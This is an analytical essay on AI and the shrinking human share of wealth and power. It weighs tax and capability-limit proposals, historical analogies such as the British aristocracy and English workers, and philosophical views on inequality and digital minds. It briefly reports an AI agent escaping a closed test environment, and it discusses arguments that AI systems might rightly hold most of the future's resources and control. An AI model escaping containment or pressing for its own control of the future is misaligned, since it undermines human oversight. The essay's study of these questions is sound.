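Keeping the human share at 50% would require a tax of 1.5% a year, paid to people as capital, while keeping it at 10% would require only 0.3%. This assumes that people keep spending the same fraction of their wealth after receiving the proceeds, and that AI systems can't avoid the tax. Keeping a share therefore looks much easier economically than politically. Stopping the decline later would require a lower tax, but people would then have a smaller share and perhaps less power to impose it.

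AI companies have proposed some policies of this kind themselves. In an April 2026 policy document, OpenAI asked the American government to tax profits from AI and create a wealth fund, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI calls the document a real improvement on earlier ones. But he also points to lobbying by OpenAI executives through Leading the Future, a political group that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry. This lobbying is a reason to put such promises into law rather than rely on a company's policy paper.

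### Limiting how far AI can exceed people

Taxes and public funds divide up wealth after AI has created it. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also has an absolute aim, which is for AI to give people as much power as possible.

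The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), justify the limits by arguing that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In terms of the commitment problem, such a limit would stop power from shifting too far before people had a reliable way to enforce promises.

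The proposal needs a measure of ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower scores. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although competitors can use them to judge the company's progress.

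Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the score an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The score doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

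Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. A brilliant engineer or judge may still be bad at guessing the next word of a random web page, so comparing human and AI scores on this task wouldn't show how far ahead the AI was in anything that matters.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. Each company would gain by going over the limit while its rivals stayed under it. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that it lost a competitive advantage as a result.

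Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These delays give people slightly more time but don't limit how far AI systems can eventually get ahead.

Limiting how capable each AI system can be wouldn't stop the human share of power from shrinking, even if every company obeyed the limit. Suppose no AI system could be more capable than a skilled person, but companies ran 792 billion AI systems. The world's eight billion people would be 1% of all workers, investors and inventors, and AI systems could come to own most of the wealth by saving a larger share of their earnings than people did.

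## What happened to groups whose share fell while their wealth rose?

Writers on AI often look to history for groups that lost share without becoming poor. Matthew Barnett cites the British aristocracy, which lost relative power as industry grew. He points out that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, because the new wealth didn't have to come from them. Other writers compare AI with the early industrial revolution, when the output of English workers grew much faster than their wages. Kulveit and colleagues mention Indigenous peoples in North America. These groups fared very differently, and each comparison has complications.

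### The British landed aristocracy

In the 1870s, some 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) in The New York Review of Books. The review gives 56% for England alone, while a review in the London Review of Books gives about 75% for England and Wales. These families lived on rent rather than work, so they are a better parallel than most for people who would live on their property in an AI economy.

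For about a century, industrial growth affected landowners much as Barnett describes. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, puts land's share of British national income at 22% in 1770 and 10% in 1860, and reports that real rents rose slowly over the period. On his figures, output per worker grew by about 80% between those years. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) puts the number of Britons in work at 4.5 million in 1760 and 12 million in 1860. If employment grew steadily, total output was about 4.4 times as high in 1860 as in 1770, so landowners' total income roughly doubled even though their share fell from 22% to 10%.

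Some families did far better. The Grosvenors owned almost worthless land west of London, which became Mayfair and Pimlico as the city grew. According to *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*, this had probably made the head of the family the richest man in Britain by 1874. He had kept land, which is in fixed supply, while the people around him got richer.

Landowners also kept their hold on government long after they had lost their leading place in the economy. In 1885 only 16% of members of parliament were landowners, while 38% came from industry and commerce, according to the history blog post *Did political establishment change* (richardjohnbr, 2011). Yet landowners were 27 of the 49 men who held cabinet office between 1868 and 1886, and 49 of the 101 between 1886 and 1914. *The changing class and educational composition of the UK political elite* (Bukodi,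 Evans and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1928 study by Harold Laski, who found that aristocrats outnumbered commoners in British cabinets until the period 1906–1916.

Political reform explains part of the eventual loss of influence. Elected councils took over the counties from the local gentry, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. Parliament also extended the vote, from about 12% of men before 1832 to a third after 1867 and all men from 1918. But the wider vote may have mattered less than one would expect. *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons* (Van Coppenolle, 2017) finds that almost half of the MPs elected in 1832 founded or continued a political dynasty, and that this proportion was already falling during the nineteenth century. It cites research that found no evidence that extending the vote hurt candidates from political families.

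Historians disagree about when British aristocrats lost their money. Cannadine's book describes a sudden financial collapse between 1875 and 1925, caused by cheap American grain and meat and by rising taxes. The London Review of Books admires the book but criticizes it for giving thousands of figures about individuals and almost no statistics. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) used probate records, the official valuations of what people own when they die, to track the wealth of hereditary peers. They found that it began to decline only after the First World War and that the decline had no link to the price of farmland.

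An earlier analysis of probate records, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), dates the serious decline to the Second World War. Newly ennobled businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers, kept the average up between the wars. The analysis leaves out land tied up in family settlements, so it could miss some of the damage that cheap grain did to estates.

The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth at death eventually fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century, in today's money, to about £5 million. Taxes were probably a major cause, since death duties rose to 65% and the top rate of income tax to 97.5%. But Bond and Morton find that tax avoidance played a greater role than historians had thought. Peers who gave their property away before they died would look poorer in the records than their families were.

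The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of all wealth around 1900 and less than 20% by the early 1980s, and aristocrats followed the same path as the rest of the rich.

Peers' average wealth has since returned to its Victorian level in real terms, though not relative to other people's. The London Review of Books attributes the recovery to profitable farming, clever tax lawyers, paying visitors and sharply rising art prices. A family could pay its tax bills almost indefinitely by selling a Titian or a Rubens once a generation. Economic growth can't increase the supply of land or old paintings, so those who still owned them gained as other people grew richer.

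Barnett's example therefore holds up well for the period before 1914, when growth reduced the aristocracy's share without making aristocrats poorer. The heavy losses came later, imposed by a state that aristocrats no longer controlled. This fits the worry that a group keeps its wealth only as long as those in power allow it, but doesn't prove it, because two world wars gave any government a reason to tax the rich. The voters who imposed those taxes also still left the average peer a multimillionaire.

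### English workers and Engels' pause

English workers' wages rose during early industrialization, but much more slowly than output. Between 1780 and 1840, according to Allen, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by 12%. Had wages kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more than they did. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits doubled. Allen calls this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845. Several recent articles apply the idea to AI, including Fortune's *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* (2026).

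The pause ended after 1840. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%, which returned labour's share of income to its old level. Over the full 120 years, wages rose to about two and a half times their starting level.

Allen explains both periods with a single model. The new inventions made it profitable to build mills and machines, as well as houses and streets for the people who worked in them. Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10% a year to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and invested it. By the middle of the century they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, and from then on wages rose with output.

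This recovery happened because machines needed workers. Allen estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2 in 1810, which means they were strong complements, so each additional machine raised workers' share of income. In Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, additional computers reduce that share. The recovery after 1840 is therefore some reason to expect wages to catch up while AI still needs people to work with it, but it doesn't suggest that labour's share will recover once AI can work without them.

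Averages also don't show who lost outright. When machines began to spin cotton, yarn became cheap and the weavers who used it prospered. Then factories installed power looms, and handloom weavers' wages and working conditions got much worse. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery would always benefit workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers (MIT Stone Center, 2026). According to *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), cotton weavers' real wages didn't rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. Many workers also had to move into unhealthy factories, where employers watched them closely and gave them little say in how they worked.

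Not everyone accepts that there was a pause. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster than Allen's figures show and output more slowly, so that workers gained the most. Allen finds neither of Clark's data series convincing. The Economist accepts that wages grew slowly but argues that they had grown no faster in the half-century before. It blames slow technical progress, noting that in 1830 all of Britain used only about 160,000 horsepower, as much as 1,000 modern cars. On Allen's figures, whether wage growth slowed depends on the dates chosen. Real wages grew by 0.39% a year from 1760 to 1800, not at all from 1800 to 1830, and by 0.86% a year from 1830 to 1860, so growth after 1800 looks normal when measured to 1860 but dismal when measured only to 1830.

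Workers had little political power during the pause. Even after the reform of 1832, only about one man in six could vote. The 1867 reform extended the vote to unskilled workers in the towns and, by Berlinski and Dewan's figures, increased the voting population by 97%. Wages had begun to catch up more than twenty years earlier, so this extension of the vote can't explain why the recovery started. Allen's model reproduces the recovery's timing without including politics.

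The vote may still have helped workers keep what they had gained. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work* concludes that workers will need political and bargaining power to get a share of the gains from AI, even if AI creates new tasks for them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. In Britain, all men got the vote in 1918, at the end of a war fought with millions of conscripts. Laski found no working-class members in any British cabinet before 1917.

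### Indigenous peoples in North America

Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous cultures of North America to illustrate what relative cultural disempowerment could look like. Modern tools let Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art, digital media spread cultural knowledge more widely, and tribes have closer ties with one another. Yet these cultures have little influence in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position.

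Indigenous cultures in the United States and Canada became marginal partly because governments and settlers took most of their land, not only because settlers' wealth and culture grew faster. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokee out of the Southeast, and thousands of them died. An 1887 law broke up many reservations into private plots, and by 1934 Native-held land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Governments also attacked the cultures directly. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving, from 1885 to 1951, and both countries sent Indigenous children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Epidemics killed more people than war did. The United States census of 1900 counted only about 237,000 Native Americans.

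Whether Indigenous peoples have become richer depends on the starting date. Since 1900 their numbers, incomes and legal rights have grown, although they remain poorer on average than other Americans and Canadians. Since European settlement began, they have gained better medicine and tools but lost most of their land and much of their power to govern themselves. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, absolute disempowerment came first, and the cultural revival is a partial recovery from it.

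Indigenous nations had bargaining power while the newcomers needed them. French and British traders bought furs from Native trappers, and each empire wanted Native allies against the other, much like two large parties that each need a small party for a majority. This bargaining power weakened when France gave up its mainland colonies in 1763, and largely disappeared once Britain and the United States stopped fighting in 1815. By then most settlers wanted land, and they could farm it without Native labour.

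Promises made to Indigenous nations then became easy to break. In an 1868 treaty, the United States reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and Congress took the hills in 1877. This illustrates the commitment problem, since nobody could hold the United States to its promise. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

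Political rights came too late to prevent any of this. The United States made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, but some states kept them from voting for decades. In Canada, many Indigenous people couldn't vote in federal elections until 1960 unless they gave up their legal status as Indians.

### Why did the groups fare so differently?

| Group | Did others still need its labour? | Could it vote or fight? | What did it share with the rising group? |
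|---|---|---|---|
| British aristocracy | No | Yes, it ran the government while its share of income fell | A country, and increasingly families and investments |
| English workers | Yes | Few could vote before 1867, but they could strike and riot | A country, though they disagreed over wages |
| Indigenous peoples | Much less after the fur trade declined | They fought but were outnumbered, and most could vote only after losing their land | Very little, and both wanted the same land |

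The workers' recovery supports the view that people do well when others need their labour. But aristocrats stayed rich for more than a century without anyone needing theirs. Laws they had largely written protected them, and they still controlled much of the government when industrialists overtook them. Indigenous peoples had neither such laws nor control of the government. As with Norway's oil, having political power before the new wealth arrives seems to help a group. The aristocracy's later history suggests that this protection can weaken over time.

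Aristocrats could also join the people who were overtaking them. *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century* estimates that Britain created 400 to 500 peerages between 1780 and 1880. Apart from those for senior judges, at most about 20 went to men who had made their money in middle-class ways. Between 1880 and 1945, nearly half of new peerages went to businessmen. Peers married the daughters of American millionaires, and a duke's grandchildren could become bankers. After a few generations, it was often hard to say which group a family belonged to, so a loss for the aristocracy as a group wasn't necessarily a loss for any aristocrat's descendants. People could buy shares in AI companies, but their families can't merge with AI systems through marriage.

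Workers also benefited from having the same biological needs as factory owners. Both needed food, clean water, houses and doctors, so an economy that served the owners also produced things that workers could use. AI systems need electricity and computer chips instead. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the cruellest states of the past depended on people, so they tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that ran on AI might survive without meeting those needs.

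Belonging to the same species as the settlers didn't protect Indigenous peoples. It may even have made things worse, because settlers wanted to farm the same land and brought diseases that spread between humans. AI systems wouldn't need food, but they might still use farmland for solar panels.

We can't use these cases to estimate how likely each outcome is, because writers picked them to illustrate a point. Anyone who looks for thriving minorities will also overlook peoples who no longer exist, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, whose last known member died in 1829. To estimate the odds, a historian would have to list every group whose share fell by some large amount in a given period, without knowing beforehand how each one fared.

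A single case can still disprove a general rule. A group with a falling share does not always get poorer, as the aristocracy's first century of decline shows. Fast growth also does not protect everybody, since Indigenous peoples were losing their land while the American economy grew enormously.

None of the cases matches the 1% world. If AI systems held the other 99%, hardly anyone would need people's labour, and people would share no biology with their rivals. They would also have started out in control of every government. The aristocracy is the closest parallel, except that aristocrats could marry into the rising group.

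If the owners of AI held the 99% instead, the parallel would be closer in that everyone involved would be human. But the aristocracy was a small minority that lost power as millions of other people got the vote. Here the owners of AI would be the small minority, and ordinary people would already have the vote. The owners could gain the same kind of control only by making those votes count for less.

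## Is a smaller share a harm if everyone can do more?

Nineteenth-century aristocrats and workers could never be sure of keeping what they had. Suppose that people in the 1% world know they will always keep ten times what they had at the start, and that the holders of the other 99% will never take any of it. Everyone can then do more than before, so it isn't obvious that the lost share harms anyone.

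### Is inequality bad if nobody is worse off?

Some philosophers think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit describes a problem for this view, which he calls the Levelling Down Objection. Suppose a natural disaster leaves the better off with only as much as everyone else, and nobody gains. The inequality disappears, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must admit that the disaster made things better in one way. They must say the same about blinding everyone who can see, which would remove an inequality without helping any blind person.

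A believer in equality can still condemn the blinding, because she can value other things too. The objection is that the blinding isn't good in any respect, not even a minor one outweighed by its horrors.

The same applies to the village where 990 people end up with ten units each and ten owners of AI end up with about 99,000 each. If a fire destroyed all but ten units of each owner's fortune, everyone in the village would be equal, but no one would have gained anything.

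Parfit is concerned with inequality in how well off people are, not in what they control. If AI systems hold the other 99%, there may be no inequality of this kind between them and people. An AI system that feels nothing and has no interests isn't better off than anyone, however much it controls.

Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends the view that inequality is bad in itself. He thinks the objection gets most of its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, which is that one situation can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. The Slogan conflicts with other things many people believe. Suppose a government uses up a country's natural resources, and this also changes who meets whom and which children are born. The people alive a century later are poor, but they would never have existed under a different policy, so the policy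 wasn't worse for any of them. Most of us still think it was bad. Temkin also appeals to the idea that people should fare as well as they deserve. A world where the worst sinners prosper and the saints suffer seems bad even if nobody in it would have done better otherwise.

Temkin himself thinks inequality is unfair when people neither chose nor deserved it, and that this unfairness is bad even if it hurts no one. But he doesn't think equality matters more than everything else. He notes that many people would prefer a world where half the population is at 2,000 and half at 1,000 to one where half is at 20 and half at 10, although the gap is a hundred times larger. Someone who agrees with him could therefore think that the village has become less fair but much better, and that the unfairness is a reason to share the gains rather than to wish them away.

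Parfit suggests a way to find out whether we object to inequality itself or only to its effects. He imagines a world whose two halves don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, so inequality between them can't cause envy or servility. Half of the people are at 100 and half at 200, and the alternative is for everyone to be at 145. If we still prefer 145 for everyone, we must either object to inequality itself or care especially about the people at 100.

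We can ask the same question about Adam Bales's scenario, in which people flourish on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. If the AI systems were so far away that people never noticed them, many of us would find it hard to say what was wrong. This suggests that in other versions we worry about what the AI systems might do to people, or what people could have done with the galaxy, rather than about the gap itself between people and AI.

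### Can taking from the top help those below?

With competitive goods, such as legal representation, a smaller share can make someone worse off in absolute terms. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that levelling down such goods can improve some people's absolute position, so even someone who doesn't care about equality may have a reason to do it (Brighouse 2004, *More on Positional Goods*).

Suppose a tenant has ten units to spend on a lawsuit, her landlord has 990, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends. Her chance is 1%. If the court lets neither side spend more than ten units, her chance rises to 50%, even though she has no more to spend. The cap isn't strictly levelling down in Parfit's sense, because the tenant benefits. Brighouse and Swift also accept that an inequality can harm people in one respect and still leave them better off overall. The tenant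 might gladly accept worse odds in court for ten times her old income.

Tyssedal thinks their claim is false as a general rule. Extra study doesn't create more good jobs, and neither does cutting back the education of the best qualified. If ten candidates compete for three jobs and we reduce the gaps in their education without changing their ranking, the same three people get the jobs. If we make everyone's education equal, employers have to choose in some other way, and they may well choose the same three. Tyssedal grants that the other seven might do better under a new selection method, but he thinks this mere possibility is too insubstantial to count as a benefit.

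His example works because only rank matters in it. In the lawsuit, the size of the gap matters too. If the court limited the landlord to 90 units, the tenant's chance of winning would rise from 1% to 10%, even though he would still spend nine times as much as she did. So Brighouse and Swift are right about contests that the weaker side sometimes wins, and Tyssedal is right about contests that the top-ranked competitors always win. But levelling down can't increase the number of winners in either kind of contest.

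Growth can sometimes make up for a smaller share. Christopher Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, argues that education, health and wealth are less positional than they look, because people with less of them can gain without moving up in rank. For example, highly educated people may start companies that hire people with less education. If levelling down education opened five jobs to the less educated but prevented the creation of six others, it would hurt the people it was supposed to help. Freiman thinks growth can also raise self-respect, because a richer society can afford more universities, film festivals and softball leagues, which give people more separate status rankings in which to excel.

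But Freiman gives political power as a standard example of a good that growth can't supply. If a government doubled everyone's votes, the people with the fewest votes would have no more power than before.

In *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, Devon Cass (2023) explains why growth helps in some of these cases but not others. A degree gives its holder an advantage only because employers choose to reward it. A law could require them to ignore qualifications that a job doesn't need, and the advantage would shrink without anyone becoming less educated. Winning a race, by contrast, means finishing ahead of everyone else, so no law or amount of growth can let everybody win. Cass thinks a person's status as a citizen is also a position relative to others, so someone whom the law ranks below other citizens can't become their equal by getting richer.

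His point about degrees suggests a remedy for the 1% world that doesn't require destroying wealth. Governments could stop the holders of the 99% from using their wealth to win elections and lawsuits, but let them use it for anything else. The holders would still be 99 times as rich as people, but the gap would matter less.

### What if everyone simply needs enough?

Parfit's Priority View, his alternative to valuing equality, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. He compares this to people high up a mountain, who find it harder to breathe because of the altitude, whether or not anyone else is lower down. In the same way, a poor person's gain matters more because she is poor, and it would matter just as much if nobody were rich.

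Someone who holds the Priority View has no reason to welcome the fire that burns the owners' fortunes. She would also think the village has greatly improved, since 990 people now have ten times as much. But Parfit writes that it is bad that the worse off are "worse off than they might have been", and the village does badly by that standard, because the owners could roughly double what every villager has by giving up 1% of their wealth. She objects because that wealth could do good, so she would drop her objection if it couldn't help anyone, for instance because it lay in galaxies too distant for the villagers to use.

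The Priority View may be closer to Temkin's view than it seems. Temkin reports Ingmar Persson's argument that the Priority View also relies on a kind of value that isn't value for anybody. If a benefit of ten could go to either a rich or a poor person, either would gain exactly ten, so someone who thinks the outcome is better if the poor person gets it can't explain the difference by pointing to a larger gain.

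Other philosophers think what matters is that everyone has enough. If "enough" is a fixed amount, a secure 1% world does very well by this standard. If everyone gained in proportion, someone who now lives on a twentieth of the average income would have half of today's average. But someone who starts with nothing would still have nothing, so these philosophers would look at how people divide their 1% before worrying about the other 99%.

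Cass points out that what counts as "enough" may also rise as other people get richer, much as Adam Smith's labourer came to need a linen shirt. If customs in the 1% world changed like this, giving everyone enough might require limits on how far ahead the richest could get.

Wealth might also be the wrong thing to measure. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, Martin O'Neill (2008) wants citizens to live together as equals, so he would object if people in the 1% world became rich but second-class citizens. The philosophers Hausman (2014) calls relational egalitarians object to some people dominating others, and a generous master can dominate someone as easily as a cruel one.

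### Would rank matter if everyone were rich?

People in Silicon Valley joke, somewhat anxiously, that they have only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass" before AI makes it impossible to earn a fortune. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tells them to worry about something else. He thinks the most likely outcomes are extinction and enormous abundance, with only a narrow range in between where a few people capture everything. Even then, he expects the winners to give some of it away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has promised to give 10% of his wealth to people who have less, so Alexander's worst case for that scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He doubts that it is worth spending the most interesting years in history trying to get a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's.

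Many readers disliked the joke, and he restated the argument more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could live as well as they do now if charities and governments redistributed about 1% of all wealth. After million-fold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He admits that workers whose jobs disappear early may suffer badly before growth arrives. He also takes for granted that property rights will survive, an assumption that *On Owning Galaxies* attributes to a lack of imagination.

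The investor in this example keeps her share because her savings grow as fast as the economy. Someone who depends on redistribution loses nearly all of hers. Alexander claims that both could live well, and that beyond a certain point more money would buy little except pride.

He concedes that pride might matter. If nobody can earn a fortune any more, a neighbour who is richer now could stay richer for ever, and some people would find this galling. But he points out that wealth is only one kind of status, and that Dolly Parton, Bernie Sanders and Malala Yousafzai all have high status of different kinds.

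In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander suggests that most people would rarely meet anyone much richer than themselves, because there are only about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has 400 billion stars. The billionaires might live together on one luxurious planet while other people settled planets with neighbours like themselves. The very rich might still own more land on Earth or more relics from before AI, but he doesn't find this inequality particularly malign.

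People who start out equal could also become unequal. Suppose everyone gets a basic income of $50,000 a year, and investments grow 1,000-fold in the first year. Someone who invested half of her income would begin the second year with $25 million, while a friend who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. The two might mind this gap more than the one between either of them and a trillionaire they never meet.

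Rudolf Laine, whom Alexander quotes in this essay, worries about the loss of ambition rather than about envy. Even in Laine's best case, which he compares to a much richer and more static Norway, people without a lot of capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. AI systems are better poets and philosophers than they are, so the only ambitions left are small social and political games among people who know each other. More wealth for everyone wouldn't change that. Alexander partly agrees. He says that if the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to make a mark on the world, and he urges his readers to take it. He also calls gradual disempowerment a serious concern, but one about democracy, freedom and the meaning of life rather than poverty.

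### Which aims can a small share satisfy?

Some aims need only limited resources. A person who wants to be healthy, see her friends and live in a pleasant house can get nearly all of what she wants with a tiny part of a very rich world's resources. But someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives can always use more resources, even whole galaxies.

We can compare these aims with simple formulas. Let h be the resources people hold. They start with one unit, have ten in the 1% world, and would have 1,000 if they kept everything. For an aim that people can satisfy, let the value of their holdings be 1 − e^(−h), which rises quickly and then levels off at 1. For an aim without limit, let the value be h. An aim in between might give equal value to every doubling of resources. The table shows how much of the best possible result people achieve for each aim.

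| Kind of aim | At the start (1 unit) | In the 1% world (10 units) | If people kept everything (1,000 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable, such as a comfortable life | 63% | 99.995% | 100% |
| Every doubling matters equally | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Unlimited, such as creating as many happy lives as possible | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

In every row, people do better in the 1% world than they did at the start. But if people had kept everything, someone with an unlimited aim could have achieved 100 times as much, while someone who wants a comfortable life would hardly notice the difference.

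This matters when people have to decide how much to risk. Suppose they could accept ten units for certain or take a gamble that would win all 1,000 units or leave them with nothing. Someone with an unlimited aim should take the gamble if the chance of winning is above 1%, while someone who wants a comfortable life should take it only if the chance is above 99.995%. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether to fight for a larger share.

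The loss also depends on the alternative. If people could keep 100% only by never building advanced AI, they would have one unit instead of ten, and the 1% world would be better for every aim in the table. But if slower development let total resources grow 100-fold and left people with half, they would have 50 units. That is five times as good as ten units for an unlimited aim, but it makes almost no difference to a comfortable life.

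Steering the long-run future depends on people's share even when we compare the 1% world only with the past. At the start, people had any influence there was over the future. If influence is proportional to resources, they end up with 1% of it, and growth doesn't make up for this. An individual loses much less, since one person among eight billion had little influence to begin with. The loss is large mainly for people who care about what humanity as a whole can decide.

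Kulveit and colleagues make this kind of argument about their scenario of relative disempowerment, in which the economy thrives but almost all activity eventually serves AI systems. For example, vast computing infrastructure might perform calculations no person can understand, for goals that don't matter to people. They write that even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, this would be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards the ends it chose.

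Their claim is hard to dispute for unlimited aims if AI systems use the 99% for things that people consider worthless. But AI systems might do some of what people would have done. If they spend a fraction f of their resources on something a person with an unlimited aim values as much as her own projects, the result is

fraction of the best possible result = 1% + 99% × f

People get 1% of what they could have had if f is zero, about 11% if it is 10%, and just over 50% if it is half. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible needn't care who creates them, so the loss depends more on AI systems' goals than on how much people own. But someone who wants humanity to make the choices itself loses just as much whatever f is, because good decisions made by other people or by a machine aren't her own.

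### What if AI systems' interests count too?

The discussion so far has covered only what AI systems do to or for people, which Matthew Barnett thinks leaves out half of the question. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects that even AI systems that don't share human goals will probably be conscious and have many human social and moral concepts. He sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than people do, and he calls it "largely arbitrary and baseless" to favour human values over theirs. We are happy for children to inherit the world even though they won't value exactly what their parents did, and he would give AI systems some control of the future on the same terms. His comparison with the British aristocracy has a moral side too, because most people don't regret that aristocrats lost power to everyone else.

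In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he also complained that the word "disempowerment" was too vague. He wanted writers to separate worse outcomes from one in which people receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living.

If Barnett is right about AI systems' moral status, a human share of 1% needn't be unequal. Suppose the other 99% belongs to 792 billion AI systems that can live as well as people can. That is 99 for every person, so each would hold as much as the average person. With ten times as many AI systems, each would hold a tenth as much, and someone who accepted the Priority View might want people to give some of their 1% away.

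But nobody has established that AI systems will be conscious, and if they aren't, no one will enjoy the 99%. The comparison with children is also too comforting. Parents spend years passing on what they care about and can usually expect their children to value friendship and dislike cruelty. An AI system that doesn't share human goals might differ from us much more than our children do. Even a conscious AI system could spend its resources on something that makes no one happy, including itself.

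An essay in Forethought's newsletter discusses which AI systems should inherit the future. Its author is only somewhat worried about people's shrinking share of influence, and much more worried about people handing control to the wrong kind of AI. The author prefers systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions to systems that roughly copy today's human values, because those values may contain serious moral errors. In terms of the formula, the author is trying to make f as large as possible, but this assumes that we could recognise good moral reasoning in a machine that disagreed with us.

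### Could a tiny human share satisfy both sides?

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) argue that if AI systems can be conscious, some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being out of resources than a human can. Such minds might think thousands of times faster than people or feel much more intense pleasure. They could also need much less energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would then have to give everything to the digital minds and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful.

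Most people would reject that conclusion, but Shulman and Bostrom show that more ordinary principles also cause problems. Suppose a government pays a basic income of $10,000 to each of eight billion people. If 792 billion digital minds then claim an equal payment from the same fund, each payment falls to $100. A digital mind might live well on that, but a person would starve. Equal votes would also give digital minds control of every election.

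One reply is that we could decide not to build super-beneficiaries. We have no duty to create them if morality is about making existing people happy rather than making more happy people. The philosopher Nicholas Agar gave a related argument against creating beings with stronger moral claims than ours, since we might then owe them what we have. But this reply doesn't help once the minds exist.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* raises a different problem for Shulman and Bostrom, who count fast reproduction as a route to super-beneficiaries. A huge population of ordinary minds isn't the same as a single mind that benefits enormously. If the same resources could give either one person another year of life or a thousand digital minds another day each, no single digital mind has a stronger claim than the person. The digital minds take priority only if we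 add their claims together, which some moral theories don't allow.

Shulman and Bostrom's own proposal avoids having to settle these disputes. They compare three ways of dividing all resources:

- 100% to people
- 100% to super-beneficiaries
- 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to people

For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the 99.99% split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be more than 90% as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as giving people everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. Each side gives up very little compared with what it could lose if the other took everything. The split is also a sensible hedge for anyone who isn't sure which moral theory is right.

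Whether a 0.01% share leaves people richer depends on growth, however. In the 1% world the total has grown 1,000-fold, so 0.01% of it would be only a tenth of what people had at the start. The total has to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01% matches their original holdings. Shulman and Bostrom expect growth far beyond that. After million-fold growth, people with 0.01% would be 100 times as rich as they were at the start.

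The deal also works only because most people's aims can mostly be satisfied with limited resources. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with human lives in particular would get 0.01% of what she hoped for and would have no reason to call that a compromise. But few people seem to want this more than they want a good life for themselves and their families, and those few could still try to persuade digital minds to help.

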